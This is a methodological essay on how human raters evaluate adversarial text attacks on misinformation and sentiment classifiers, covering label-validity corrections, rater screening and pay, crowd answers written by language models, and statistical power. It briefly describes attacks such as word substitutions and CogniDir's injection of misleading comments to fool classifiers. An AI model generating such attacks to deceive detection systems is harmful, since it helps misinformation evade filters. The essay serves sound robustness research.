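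The Polish and French annotators also had whole articles to read. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, studied how much a short text reveals. Eight experts examined 1,230 claims of one or two sentences from 29 datasets. They decided whether an AI system could determine each claim's truth from the text alone, only with a web search, or not even with a search. For example, a reader can't check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. All eight experts found that at least half of the claims needed a search or couldn't be checked even with one. In 24 of the 29 datasets, more than a quarter of the claims may be impossible to assess even with a search.

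Longer texts did better. Six of nine paragraph datasets passed the same test, but an AI system judged these, and it tended to be more lenient than the experts. Cutting each article to its first sentence probably made the truth much harder for crowdworkers to judge, because they need the missing context just as an AI system does.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Label ratings can be useful even if raters make mistakes, as long as researchers know how often. Take a task with two labels. Let $v$ be the share of adversarial examples that are valid, so that the other $1-v$ now have the opposite label, and let $p$ be the probability that a rater labels a text correctly. A rater's answer matches the original label if the example is valid and the rater is right, or if it is invalid and the rater is wrong. The expected share of matches is therefore

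$$m = vp + (1-v)(1-p),$$

which gives

$$v = \frac{m+p-1}{2p-1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same kind of correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* labelled film and service reviews, and $p$ was 0.8878 on the originals and $m$ was 0.7186 on the adversarial examples. The formula gives a $v$ of about 0.78, so about 22% of the examples had lost their label. The simple subtraction in the previous section gave 17%, which is too low because a rater who misreads a text whose label has changed will match the old label by accident.

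The correction assumes that every altered text still has one of the two labels, that the dataset's labels are right, and that raters are as accurate on altered texts as on originals. If clumsy wording had reduced the participants' accuracy on the altered reviews to 83%, for instance, $v$ would be 0.83 instead of 0.78.

As $p$ approaches 0.5, the match rate carries less information about $v$. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of error for $v$ when each of 100 texts gets one answer and about half the answers match.

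| Rater accuracy | Match rate if no labels survive | Match rate if all labels survive | Margin of error for $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | ±10 points |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | ±12 points |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | ±20 points |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | ±49 points |
| 55% | 45% | 55% | ±98 points |

If raters are right 55% of the time, the match rates of the best and worst possible attacks differ by only 10 percentage points. The correction stretches those 10 points over the whole range from 0 to 1, so it multiplies the sampling error by ten. A hundred answers would therefore give almost no information about $v$, and reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 9,600 answers.

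Small errors in $p$ matter just as much at this level. If 54% of the answers match, $v$ is 0.90 when the accuracy $p$ is 55%, 0.70 when it is 60%, and an impossible 1.17 when it is 53%.

### Testing raters on the originals

Researchers can measure $p$ by having raters label unaltered texts from the same dataset before they rate any adversarial examples. *R&R* could have included 100 original sentences, as many as it used for each attack. Accuracy near 50% would have justified leaving out the label question, while 80% would have allowed the study to go ahead with a correction. Without such a test, the claim that the task was too hard for crowdworkers is plausible but unproven.

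A single accuracy figure may not be enough, because raters can be better at recognising one label than the other. If raters recognise 90% of true reports but only 40% of fake ones, their average accuracy is 65%. An attack that alters only fake reports and preserves every label would then get a match rate of 40%. With $p = 0.65$, the formula would give the share of valid examples as 17%, when it is 100%.

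This mistake is easy to make in misinformation research, where the attacker often wants to pass off non-credible texts as credible, and BODEGA includes a test of that kind. The solution is to measure accuracy separately for each label. If raters recognise a share $f$ of fake texts and a share $t$ of true ones, the estimate for fake originals is

$$v = \frac{m+t-1}{f+t-1}.$$

In the example this gives the correct answer, 100%.

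Even separate figures can mislead if raters take bad writing as a sign of fake news. In the altered version of the jazz story, the bassist of "Undeclared Corn" has "depicted frustration" over the "5 4 moment signature". A rater who can't tell whether the story is true might call it fake because it is badly written. Fake originals would then appear to keep their label and true ones to lose it, even if the attack had changed no facts. Testing raters on well-written originals can't reveal this bias. Researchers could test for it by making some true reports clumsier without changing their claims, then checking whether raters call them fake more often.

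### Asking whether the claims have changed

Raters can judge whether two versions of a report make the same claims without knowing whether the report is true. If the versions make the same claims, both are true or both are false. The similarity ratings in *R&R* come close to testing this, because raters judged whether the two sentences "have the same meaning". The form also included a warning not to trust the events described. On the fake-news dataset, the average scores were 3.81 for R&R's own attack, 3.67 for CLARE and 3.58 for TextFooler, all below 4, the score for "agree".

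A general question about meaning can still miss a small factual change. In the jazz story, replacing "local" with "regional" hardly matters, but changing the band's name from Unexpected Corn to Undeclared Corn would make a true story false. A rater could still reasonably give the pair a 4. It would be safer to ask whether both versions give the same names, numbers and dates and describe the same people doing the same things.

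If an adversarial edit leaves a text's claims unchanged, a label based on their truth is still correct. The label may also be correct when the claims change, because a false claim usually turns into another false claim. The share of examples with unchanged claims is therefore a lower bound on the share whose labels are preserved.

The question works less well for labels that depend on style. One of BODEGA's propaganda sentences begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and then praises the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. Replacing "hysteria" with "objections" would leave the claim about Russia intact but might remove what made the sentence propaganda.

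Przybyła and colleagues used a related approach to check BODEGA's automatic score. If an attack fools the classifier, its score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for similarity in meaning, as measured by a language model, and one for the share of characters left unchanged. Otherwise the score is 0. They avoided setting a minimum similarity because it is hard to decide how much of a news item can change before its label no longer applies.

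They then took the 20 highest-scoring adversarial examples from each task, all from BERTAttack against one LSTM-based classifier, and judged for themselves how much each differed from its original. In the most serious category, the changes were so large that the original credibility label might no longer apply. This category contained eight of the 20 rumours, five of the fact-checking texts, one hyperpartisan article and no propaganda sentences. The other 66 of the 80 examples (82.5%) had kept their meaning.

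The fact-checking texts often failed because the attack had changed a name or a number. In rumour threads, changing a word or two could alter the meaning of the whole thread, because the replies seldom repeat the original post. News articles are more repetitive, and in 13 of the 20 hyperpartisan articles the changes affected only a few unimportant sentences. The researchers counted these as successful attacks, which makes sense for a label about political slant but less sense for one about accuracy, since one false sentence can make an article inaccurate.

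The 82.5% figure probably overstates how well the attack works, since it comes from the examples with the best automatic scores. Even high scores don't guarantee that the label is preserved, because a quarter of the best-scoring fact-checking texts may have lost theirs. For example, changing one digit in a 300-character text can change its label while leaving 99.7% of the characters unchanged.

Later work still uses these scores. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) evaluates its attack with them on the same four tasks. A human check can add a lot to these scores. The one in the BeamAttack paper found that only 7% of a sample of altered texts had kept their meaning.

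### Evidence and expertise

Researchers can also give raters the information they lack. BODEGA's fact-checking texts already include it, since each pairs a claim with sentences from Wikipedia. For example, one text pairs the claim that David Bowie sold records only in Jamaica with an estimate that he sold 140 million worldwide. Any careful reader can see that the evidence refutes the claim, so raters could judge the label of an altered version just as they judge the label of an altered film review.

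But BODEGA lets an attack alter the evidence as well as the claim. Raters who see the altered evidence can judge whether it still refutes the altered claim, which is the classifier's task. They would need the original evidence to judge whether the claim is true of the real David Bowie. A study should therefore state which version of the evidence its raters saw.

Most news items don't come with evidence, so someone has to search for it, and the results of Thibault and colleagues suggest that a search won't settle many short claims. Searching helps even less with satire, because nobody publishes rebuttals of stories about invented people.

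Training raters in a definition should help with labels such as "propaganda", but they won't learn from it which senator a sentence refers to or whether an event took place. For the main part of their dataset, Dzienisiewicz and colleagues trained 161 annotators, all experts and students in political science and journalism. The researchers still considered a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4 to be good enough agreement.

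Leaving out the label question, as *R&R* did, avoids collecting answers that may be close to guesses. But it also means that no human checked whether the successful attacks preserved the label. R&R's attack fooled BERT on 57.0% of the fake-news sentences that BERT had classified correctly, and nobody knows how many of the altered sentences were still valid examples. They had all passed a strict similarity filter, but the hate-speech ratings show that this filter doesn't guarantee that the label is preserved. The 57.0% is best read as an upper limit on the share of sentences for which the attack found a valid example.

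### Leaving the news text alone

An attack can avoid this problem by leaving the news text unchanged. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that read an article together with its readers' comments. Their attack adds misleading comments without changing the article. Comments can't change whether the article is true, so its label stays the same and raters don't have to check it.

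The human evaluation instead tested whether the generated comments were convincing. Two graduate-level annotators judged 540 comments, 30 from each of 18 combinations of dataset, label and type of manipulation. They decided whether each comment was relevant to the article, sounded natural, matched the intended type of manipulation (such as distorting facts) and could plausibly mislead a reader. A comment passed if it met the first three criteria, and 90.6% did.

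The annotators' kappa for whether a comment passed was 0.72, well above the 0.42 in the Polish pilot. The two studies used different people and texts, but a difference in this direction is expected, because readers can judge from the page whether a comment is relevant and natural but often can't tell whether a news story is true. The 0.72 measures agreement about the quality of the comments, so it isn't evidence that people agree on what is fake news.

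## Who should the raters be, and how are they screened?

Raters can judge an altered film review without the outside knowledge they would need for fake news, but they still need good English and the patience to read closely. Few studies test for either. Researchers who use crowdsourcing platforms mostly screen raters by their past record and location.

| Study | Where the people came from | Screening | Pay |
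|---|---|---|---|
| *R&R* | Mechanical Turk | United States; approval rate above 95% | Not reported |
| Morris and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | United States, Canada or Australia; over 5,000 completed tasks; approval rate above 99% | 2 to 6 cents per answer |
| *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* | Mechanical Turk | United States, Canada or United Kingdom; over 1,000 completed tasks; approval rate above 98% | $12.40 per task |
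| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | 200 from Prolific, 178 volunteers | Prolific participants only: approval rate of at least 80%; two attention checks | £3 per questionnaire on Prolific |
| Herel and colleagues | A student research group's contacts | Five adults, all native speakers or certified at the highest level of English | At least the minimum wage |
| Xu and colleagues | Figure Eight, another crowdsourcing platform | United States, United Kingdom, Australia or Canada; a quiz, then continuous control questions | Not reported |

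The filters in the third row applied to the crowdworkers who altered the reviews. Other people, recruited on Prolific, rated the results.

### What each filter can detect

A rater's approval rate is useful when earlier requesters could spot bad work, such as a mistyped address. It's much less useful when the earlier tasks asked for opinions, because a requester can't easily prove that a fluency score of 4 should have been a 2, so someone who clicks through rating tasks without reading may keep an excellent record.

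A minimum number of past tasks makes a high approval rate harder to achieve by luck. A worker with 5,000 tasks and a rate of 99% has had only 50 rejections, whereas 19 acceptances out of 20 would be weak evidence of reliability. But a high minimum also favors people who do many tasks, some of whom may have reached it by working fast. Morris and colleagues also added a rule to stop workers who had already submitted many answers from taking too many of the new tasks.

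A location filter excludes a fluent English speaker in Nigeria and admits a Texas resident who reads little English. It also does not test whether a rater can notice that "just memorable" has two readings.

Herel and colleagues screened their raters directly for English proficiency and asked for proof. Two of the five were native speakers, and the other three had certificates at level C2, the highest in the Common European Framework. The researchers wanted fluent readers because half of their datasets consisted of tweets, full of online abbreviations and cultural references. They also let the raters look up unfamiliar expressions in a search engine or dictionary. A certificate doesn't show that a rater will read the hundredth pair of sentences as carefully as the first, but raters whom the researchers can contact have more reason to take care than anonymous workers do.

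An attention check typically tells raters to pick a particular answer, so it catches people who don't read the instructions. But someone can pass it and still be a poor judge of grammar.

### How long does the pay allow?

Pay affects raters' incentive to read carefully. Morris and colleagues paid 6 cents for comparing two passages. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that covers 30 seconds of work, in which a typical reader gets through about 120 words. This is more than enough time to read two one-sentence film reviews of 20 words each. But a worker who read two full IMDB reviews would earn only about $1.70 an hour if they were as long as those in the study by Meng and Wattenhofer, which averaged 258 words. Workers therefore had a strong incentive to skim long reviews.

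The Prolific raters in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* received £1.50 for judging 30 film reviews. Raters in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* received an average of £9.89 an hour. At that rate, £1.50 would cover about nine minutes, or 18 seconds per review, which is enough time to read about 70 words. The raters may well have read for longer and earned less. Their sentiment scores for unaltered reviews correlated closely with the dataset's labels, so if they did skim, a quick look seems to be enough to tell whether a reviewer liked the film. It may not be enough to judge naturalness, because that score can depend on noticing one odd word near the end.

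The people who altered the reviews had a harder job. The researchers expected the $12.40 task to take less than an hour, but the final stage alone took 111 minutes on average, which works out to at most $6.70 an hour. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, so a few very long sessions, perhaps with breaks, must have raised the average, and the typical worker probably earned somewhat more per hour.

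### A quiz before the task

Xu and colleagues used the most thorough screening in the table. They answered the questions for 10% of their texts themselves and used these as control questions. Each worker first took a quiz of ten control questions and needed at least 80% to continue. Every page of ten questions then contained one more control question, which looked like the others. Workers had to keep their score at or above 80% throughout, and nobody saw the same control question twice.

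If a rater answers a share $p$ of such questions correctly in the long run, and the answers are independent, the chance of passing the quiz is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

| Long-run share correct | Chance of passing the quiz |
|---|---|
| 33% (guessing among three answers) | 0.3% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |

The quiz is therefore very good at stopping people who guess. It is less good at separating adequate raters from mediocre ones, since more than a third of raters who are right only 70% of the time pass, and almost a third of those exactly at the required standard fail. The later control questions give the researchers more chances to remove mediocre raters.

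Control questions also catch people who pass the quiz honestly and then stop reading, though perhaps not quickly. If the running score includes the quiz, a worker who got all ten quiz questions right and then guessed would take about five pages, on average, to fall below 80%, and would by then have submitted some 45 worthless answers. A worker who passed with eight would be excluded after one mistake. Counting only the most recent control questions would treat the two more equally. Researchers can also discard all the answers of anyone who is later excluded.

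A control question needs a reliable correct answer. For sentiment, researchers can choose reviews that are clearly positive or negative. But whether one sentence is a "good paraphrase" of another is partly a matter of taste, and a worker who fails such a question may just have a stricter standard than whoever wrote the answer. Screening with such questions could raise agreement by removing raters who disagree with the researchers. Extreme cases would be safer, such as an original paired with a review of a different restaurant, which can't be a paraphrase by any standard.

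### What the screened raters said

The workers who passed the quiz answered three questions:

1. Is the altered text a good paraphrase of the original? Workers could answer yes, no or "somewhat yes".
2. Does the altered text sound natural? The choices were "very unnatural", "somewhat natural" and "natural".
3. Is its sentiment positive or negative? Workers could also choose "cannot tell".

The raters saw the original only for the first question. The third question let them say that they couldn't judge, unlike the label question in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* The second question is flawed because two of its three answers are on the natural side, so a rater who finds a sentence slightly unnatural has to choose between "very unnatural" and "somewhat natural". Many would presumably choose the milder answer, which would make the attacks look better.

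The study covered TextFooler and two attacks that need access to the classifier's internal workings, HotFlip and TYC. The researchers ran each at a weak and a strong setting. On Yelp reviews, the classifier was right about 90% of the time under the weak setting and about 70% under the strong one. For each attack and setting, the researchers sampled 25 examples that had gone from positive to negative and 25 that had gone from negative to positive. They also had workers judge the naturalness and sentiment of 50 unaltered texts.

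Workers found the unaltered texts largely fluent and usually labeled them with the expected sentiment. On Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, only TextFooler produced acceptable paraphrases. Fluency generally got worse as the attacks got stronger. HotFlip's texts were only slightly less natural than the originals at the weak setting, but clearly less natural at the strong setting.

TextFooler was the exception. At the strong setting, its texts scored slightly higher for fluency than the unaltered ones. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that its substitutes fit their context very well. That is doubtful, because there is no obvious reason why swapping in near-synonyms would improve a sentence, and Jin and colleagues had found a slight drop in fluency.

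The comparison texts were a random sample of originals, not the originals of the reviews that TextFooler altered, so a simpler explanation is that the altered reviews may have been better written to begin with.

The results for sentiment are harder to interpret. The paper concludes that all the attacks sacrifice the original sentiment to fool the classifier, and in a way "cheat" by reversing what the review says. But it also reports that for HotFlip and TextFooler, the two better attacks, raters agreed with the original label more often at the strong setting than at the weak one. If stronger attacks cheat more, agreement should fall. With only 50 texts in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

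The screening procedure is sensible, but the paper doesn't show how much it improved the ratings. The paper doesn't report how many workers failed the quiz or how unscreened workers would have answered the same questions.

### Does screening work?

Morris and colleagues had the strictest approval filter in the table but still wanted more screening. In their notes for future surveys, they write that they would use a small qualifying task to find workers who are good at the job, mix in some easy items with known answers, and reject the work of anyone who did badly on those items. Xu and colleagues did something close to this in the same year.

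In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate short stories, some written by people and some by a language model. The teachers' ratings distinguished the two kinds of story, but the workers' ratings did not, even though the workers had been strictly filtered by past record. The workers improved when they saw a human-written and a machine-written story together, which gave them something to calibrate against. The paper also surveyed 45 earlier studies of generated text and found that most left out crucial details of their Mechanical Turk tasks.

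Adversarial examples may be easier to judge than whole stories, because a clumsy synonym is easier to notice than a weak plot. Morris and colleagues required workers to have a 99% approval rate and showed them one film review at a time. The workers labelled altered reviews as altered 38.4 percentage points more often than unaltered ones, but the approval requirement probably had little to do with this. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, the gap was 38.9 points, even though Prolific participants needed an approval rate of only 80% and almost half of the raters were volunteers with no approval record. The texts and attacks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives no sign that the stricter filter improved judgement.

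Raters who pass a qualifying test can agree with one another without necessarily being right. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers two rounds of tests before having them evaluate automatic summaries. The workers who passed agreed strongly with one another, but they agreed with experts less than the researchers had hoped.

Practice doesn't guarantee that people follow instructions either. The crowdworkers in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* had approval rates above 98% and went through three preparatory stages. They wrote film reviews with a given sentiment, then wrote reviews designed to fool the classifier, then swapped words in existing reviews with no restrictions. They didn't have to preserve meaning and grammar until the fourth stage. The new rules clearly made a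 difference, since the success rate fell from 86% in the third stage to 49% in the fourth, but many of the successful edits still changed the review's sentiment, which the rules forbade.

The researchers also tried the fourth stage with academics experienced in language processing, who fooled the classifier even less often than the crowdworkers. The academics may have been worse at finding weak spots, or they may have taken the rules more seriously. We can't tell which without ratings of their texts.

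### How much does English proficiency matter?

The participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* included 59 people with limited working proficiency in English, 183 with professional proficiency and 136 native or bilingual speakers. The table shows how each group judged the adversarial examples.

| | Limited | Professional | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct label | 72.4% | 72.6% | 70.7% |
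| Suspected a computer had altered the text | 54.8% | 64.6% | 57.0% |
| Found the altered words, when told how many | 48.6% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Said the attack had added grammar errors | 31.7% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| Clarity of meaning (1 to 4) | 2.65 | 2.63 | 2.55 |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | 2.26 | 2.00 | 2.15 |

Raters' English proficiency made no significant difference to their labels. This is plausible for short reviews, since learners meet words like "terrible" and "delicious" early. But the group with limited proficiency was small and gave only about 295 labels for adversarial examples. If we treat those labels as independent, the 1.7-point gap between that group and native speakers has a margin of error of about 6 points. These results rule out a large advantage for native speakers, but not one of 4 points.

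The groups differed most clearly on grammar. Native speakers reported added errors in 45.0% of the examples, compared with 31.7% for the limited group. If the native speakers are right, a study that used only weaker readers would miss almost a third of the examples with added errors. The limited group also seems slightly more lenient in the two rows on meaning, perhaps because people who are unsure of a word give the text the benefit of the doubt.

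The paper says that participants with professional proficiency were more accurate at detecting adversarial text. The 64.6% figure doesn't establish this, because it covers only the altered texts, and the paper gives no figures by proficiency for the originals. Native speakers suspected fewer altered texts than the professional group did, so the difference seems at least as likely to reflect general suspicion as skill.

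The paper's results for meaning preservation also seem inconsistent. The paper reports a significant difference only between native speakers and the limited group, whose averages differ by 0.11. But the professional group's average is 0.26 below the limited group's, and the professional group is larger than the native group, so one would expect that difference to be significant too. Either the table or the statement about significance may contain an error.

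Whether raters need excellent English depends on what the ratings are for. Researchers checking whether an attack added errors need raters who can recognise them, but testing whether a phishing email would fool its recipients requires people like those recipients, many of whom read English as a second language. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* recruited raters at several levels of English proficiency to represent the population better.

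### Answers written by language models

All of these filters assume that the person who accepts the task also does it. That assumption was reasonable when Xu et al. and Morris et al. collected their ratings in 2020, but it's much weaker now.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that between 33% and 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they asked to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. They based this on keystroke logs and a program trained to recognise machine-written text. A follow-up the same year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that around 30% of workers used a model when given no instructions about such tools. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this rate by about half.

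Those figures come from writing tasks, where using a model saves a lot of effort. Raters have less to gain from pasting a text into a chatbot, because choosing a number from 1 to 5 takes a second or two once they have read it. But a rating gives far less evidence of model use than the whole summaries Veselovsky and colleagues analysed, since a 4 from a model looks the same as a 4 from a person.

Automated accounts are a bigger threat to rating studies, because they complete surveys with no effort from their owners. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood built a program that fills in surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks and got past questions designed to expose machines. If the two checks in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* were standard, such a program would pass both about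 99.6% of the time.

A quiz on the task itself is unlikely to be much better at detecting answers from a language model. Current models can easily classify the sentiment of a short Yelp review, and when researchers make control questions clearer to be fair to human raters, they also make them easier for a model.

Answers that raters get from a model can distort a result without making it look strange. Suppose people would label 90% of the originals and 70% of the altered texts correctly, while a model would label 95% of both correctly. If 30% of the answers came from the model, the study would report 91.5% and 77.5%. The attack would appear to lower accuracy by 14 points instead of 20, and the raters would look slightly more reliable than they were. If the substituted words misled the model as they misled the classifier, the attack could instead look more damaging than it was. In either case,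 the ratings would no longer be an independent human check.

Recruiting people whom the researchers can identify, as Herel and colleagues did, keeps out automated accounts. But their five raters could still have used chatbots, since they worked through online forms and were allowed to search the web. To be sure that the judgements are human, researchers would have to watch people make them, which is practical for five raters but hardly for 378.

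## How many examples and raters are enough?

Even careful raters can produce a misleading average if there are too few of them or they rate too few texts. Most of the human evaluations surveyed in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* had fewer than ten raters, but the published counts are only a rough guide.

For example, the survey lists ten participants for Morris and colleagues, but ten is the number of workers who judged each text. The workers could differ from text to text, so the total was probably higher.

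A study with many answers overall can also have few about individual attacks. In the first part of the survey's own 378-person study, participants gave 192 answers about TextFooler's texts, but only 101 about FGA's and 88 about IGA's. The design called for everyone to see one text from every attack during the questionnaire. The paper's tables show 378 evaluations for each of the other seven attacks, but only 159 for FGA and 154 for IGA, so most participants never saw a text from at least one of those two attacks.

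The number of texts matters as much as the number of raters. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons between a new system and its best rival, from 41 papers at a large language-processing conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 texts or fewer, and most collected three answers per text, though about a third didn't report that number. The rating studies of *R&R* and Morris and colleagues are typical in size, with 100 texts per attack and dataset.

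Statistical tests are also uncommon. According to a 2021 survey by van der Lee and colleagues, cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), only 23% of papers on text generation reported a statistical analysis of their results.

### More texts or more raters?

Chance can affect an average rating because the sampled texts may be better or worse than the attack's usual output, and the raters may be stricter or more lenient than other people.

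Suppose that $n$ texts get $k$ answers each, and that every answer comes from a different person. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of the texts' true scores, meaning the averages they would get from an unlimited number of raters. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of individual answers around a text's true score. The standard error, which measures how far the study's average typically lands from the attack's true average, is then

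$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nk}}.$$

More answers per text reduce only the second term. The table shows the effect on a five-point scale if $\sigma_t$ is 0.8 and $\sigma_e$ is 1.

| Texts | Answers per text | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.08 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
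| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.04 |

With 100 texts, adding raters can't bring the standard error below 0.08, because it doesn't reduce the error that comes from sampling only 100 texts. Spreading 1,000 answers over 1,000 texts gives the most precise average. Several answers per text are still necessary for purposes such as deciding whether a particular text has kept its label or measuring how much raters disagree.

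The formula changes if the same few people rate everything, as TextFooler's two volunteers may have done. If raters' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of two raters has a standard error of at least $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$, however many texts they read. When the same two raters judge two attacks, their leniency cancels out of the comparison, but their particular dislikes don't. A rater who hates typing errors will mark down an attack that adds them, and two such raters could decide the result.

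This explains why Card and colleagues recommend more workers per text in particular. In their simulated experiments, the same workers rate every text, so adding a worker per text also adds a worker to the study. A study therefore needs enough texts and enough different workers, because many of one can't make up for too few of the other.

### Is 0.92 better than 0.85?

*R&R* reports a mean label match on film reviews of 0.92 for TextFooler and 0.85 for its own attack. With 100 sentences per attack, this gap could easily be due to chance.

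A set of scores between 0 and 1 with mean $p$ has a variance of at most $p(1-p)$, which it reaches when every score is exactly 0 or 1. Half marks make the variance smaller. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{100} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.045.$$

The gap of 0.07 is about 1.6 times this maximum standard error. A difference is conventionally considered significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which requires a gap of about 1.96 standard errors. The true standard error might be small enough for the gap to reach that threshold, but checking this would require the individual scores.

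The calculation assumes that each attack was rated on 100 sentences per dataset. The paper doesn't state this outright, but its scores suggest it. If the researchers had split 100 sentences evenly over the five datasets, each average would come from 40 answers. An average of 40 whole-number scores is always a multiple of 0.025, and no multiple of 0.025 rounds to 2.44, CLARE's similarity score on film reviews.

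On hate speech, TextFooler scored 0.46 and CLARE 0.81. The standard error of the difference is at most 0.063, so the gap of 0.35 is at least 5.5 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. Intermediate gaps need more caution, because three attacks on four datasets allow 12 comparisons. Even if the attacks were equally good, one of the 12 could quite easily pass the 5% test by chance.

Sampling error also affects the paper's claim that at least 76% of its attack's examples preserve the label. That 76% is the attack's mean label match on hate speech, its lowest on any dataset. With 100 sentences, the 95% margin of error could be as large as 8 points, so the true mean might be below 70%.

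The comparison would be more precise if both attacks had altered the same 100 originals. Suppose TextFooler lost the label on 8 of them and R&R's attack on 15. If the 8 were all among the 15, the attacks would differ on seven originals, and TextFooler would have done better on all seven. If the attacks were equally good, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would occur only about 1.6% of the time. If the two sets of failures shared just one original, TextFooler would have done better on 14 and worse on 7, a split that could easily occur by chance ($p \approx 0.19$). Card and colleagues describe this paired comparison, called McNemar's test, for two classifiers run on the same texts.

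### Planning for a difference

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. If the true label-match scores on film reviews are 0.92 and 0.85, a study with 100 sentences per attack has a power of only about 35%, assuming all the scores are 0 or 1. Reaching 80% takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.92 \times 0.08 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.07^2} \approx 320$$

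sentences per attack. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power.

The same formula shows how quickly the required number grows as the difference shrinks. In the table, one attack keeps the label on 90% of its texts, each text has a single verdict, and the study has 80% power.

| Share of labels the other attack keeps | Texts needed per attack |
|---|---|
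| 70% | about 60 |
| 75% | about 100 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 680 |
| 88% | about 3,800 |

One hundred texts per attack are therefore enough to detect a gap of about 15 points, but not one of 5 points.

Ratings on a scale raise the same problem. Card and colleagues used several large datasets to estimate how much texts and raters vary, then simulated thousands of studies. The most common design, with three workers and 100 texts, has too little power to detect a difference smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. This assumes the higher of the two levels of variation they considered, which was typical of most of their datasets. Even at the lower level, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes ten or more answers for each of 100 texts. R&R's fluency lead on AG's News is 0.22 of a point, or 0.055 on the 0-to-1 scale, and is based on two answers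 per text.

A small study that finds a significant difference will probably overestimate its size. Card and colleagues give an example in which 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A study of 25 people has about a 30% chance of a significant result. For a significant result in B's favor, at least 18 of the 25 (72%) must choose B, so every such result overstates the true 65%. If researchers published only those results, all the published figures would be too high.

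Low power also makes it risky to read "not significant" as "no difference". *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* found that the share of correct labels was not significantly lower for TextFooler's and FGA's texts than for the originals, but it used a strict significance level of 1%. Given the number of answers, it had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 8 points for TextFooler or 11 points for FGA, so it could easily have missed a drop of 4 points.

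Researchers can estimate the power of a planned study by simulating it. They assume a difference between the attacks and a realistic amount of variation among texts and raters, generate artificial ratings, and run the test they intend to use. They repeat this thousands of times, and the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction is the estimated power. Realistic values for the variation are hard to choose because few papers report them, but a small pilot or another study's published ratings can help.

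### Several answers from one person

The calculations so far treat answers as independent, but answers from one rater usually aren't. A rater who suspects that every text was altered may call five in a row "computer-altered". We learn less about the texts from those five answers than we would from the answers of five different raters.

Suppose that each rater gives $m$ answers and that any two answers from the same rater have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

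$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The tests in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* don't appear to correct for this. For the label question, the paper reports a $Z$ of −12.79, meaning the share of correct labels for adversarial examples was almost 13 standard errors below that for the originals. Treating all 3,546 answers as independent reproduces that value. The conclusion would still hold even if the standard error were three times as large. Every participant also judged both kinds of text, so individual tendencies partly cancel out in this comparison.

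Differences between raters don't cancel when the study compares groups of people, as with the 7.6-point gap in suspicion between participants with professional English proficiency and native speakers. If the answers were independent, with about 800 from one group and 600 from the other, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors and significant at the paper's 1% level. But each person gave between four and five of these answers on average. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the gap would be 2.2 standard errors and no longer significant at that level.

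Several answers about the same text can also be correlated, because a badly damaged text will look suspicious to most readers. Morris and colleagues collected 1,000 answers about 100 adversarial examples in their test of suspicion. If the answers about each text had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only as much information as about 357 independent answers, and the margin of error would be 5 percentage points instead of 3.

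A mixed-effects model can handle both kinds of correlation. Its simplest form is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta a_j + u_i + v_j + e_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score for text $j$, and $a_j$ is 1 if the text is adversarial and 0 if it is an original. The attack's average effect is $\beta$. The term $u_i$ is how lenient the rater is compared with other raters, $v_j$ is how good the text is compared with others of its kind, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The software estimates how much the $u$'s and $v$'s vary, and the standard error for $\beta$ allows for that variation. Researchers can also let $\beta$ differ between raters, because some people are more sensitive to an attack's changes than others. For yes-or-no answers they can use a logistic version.

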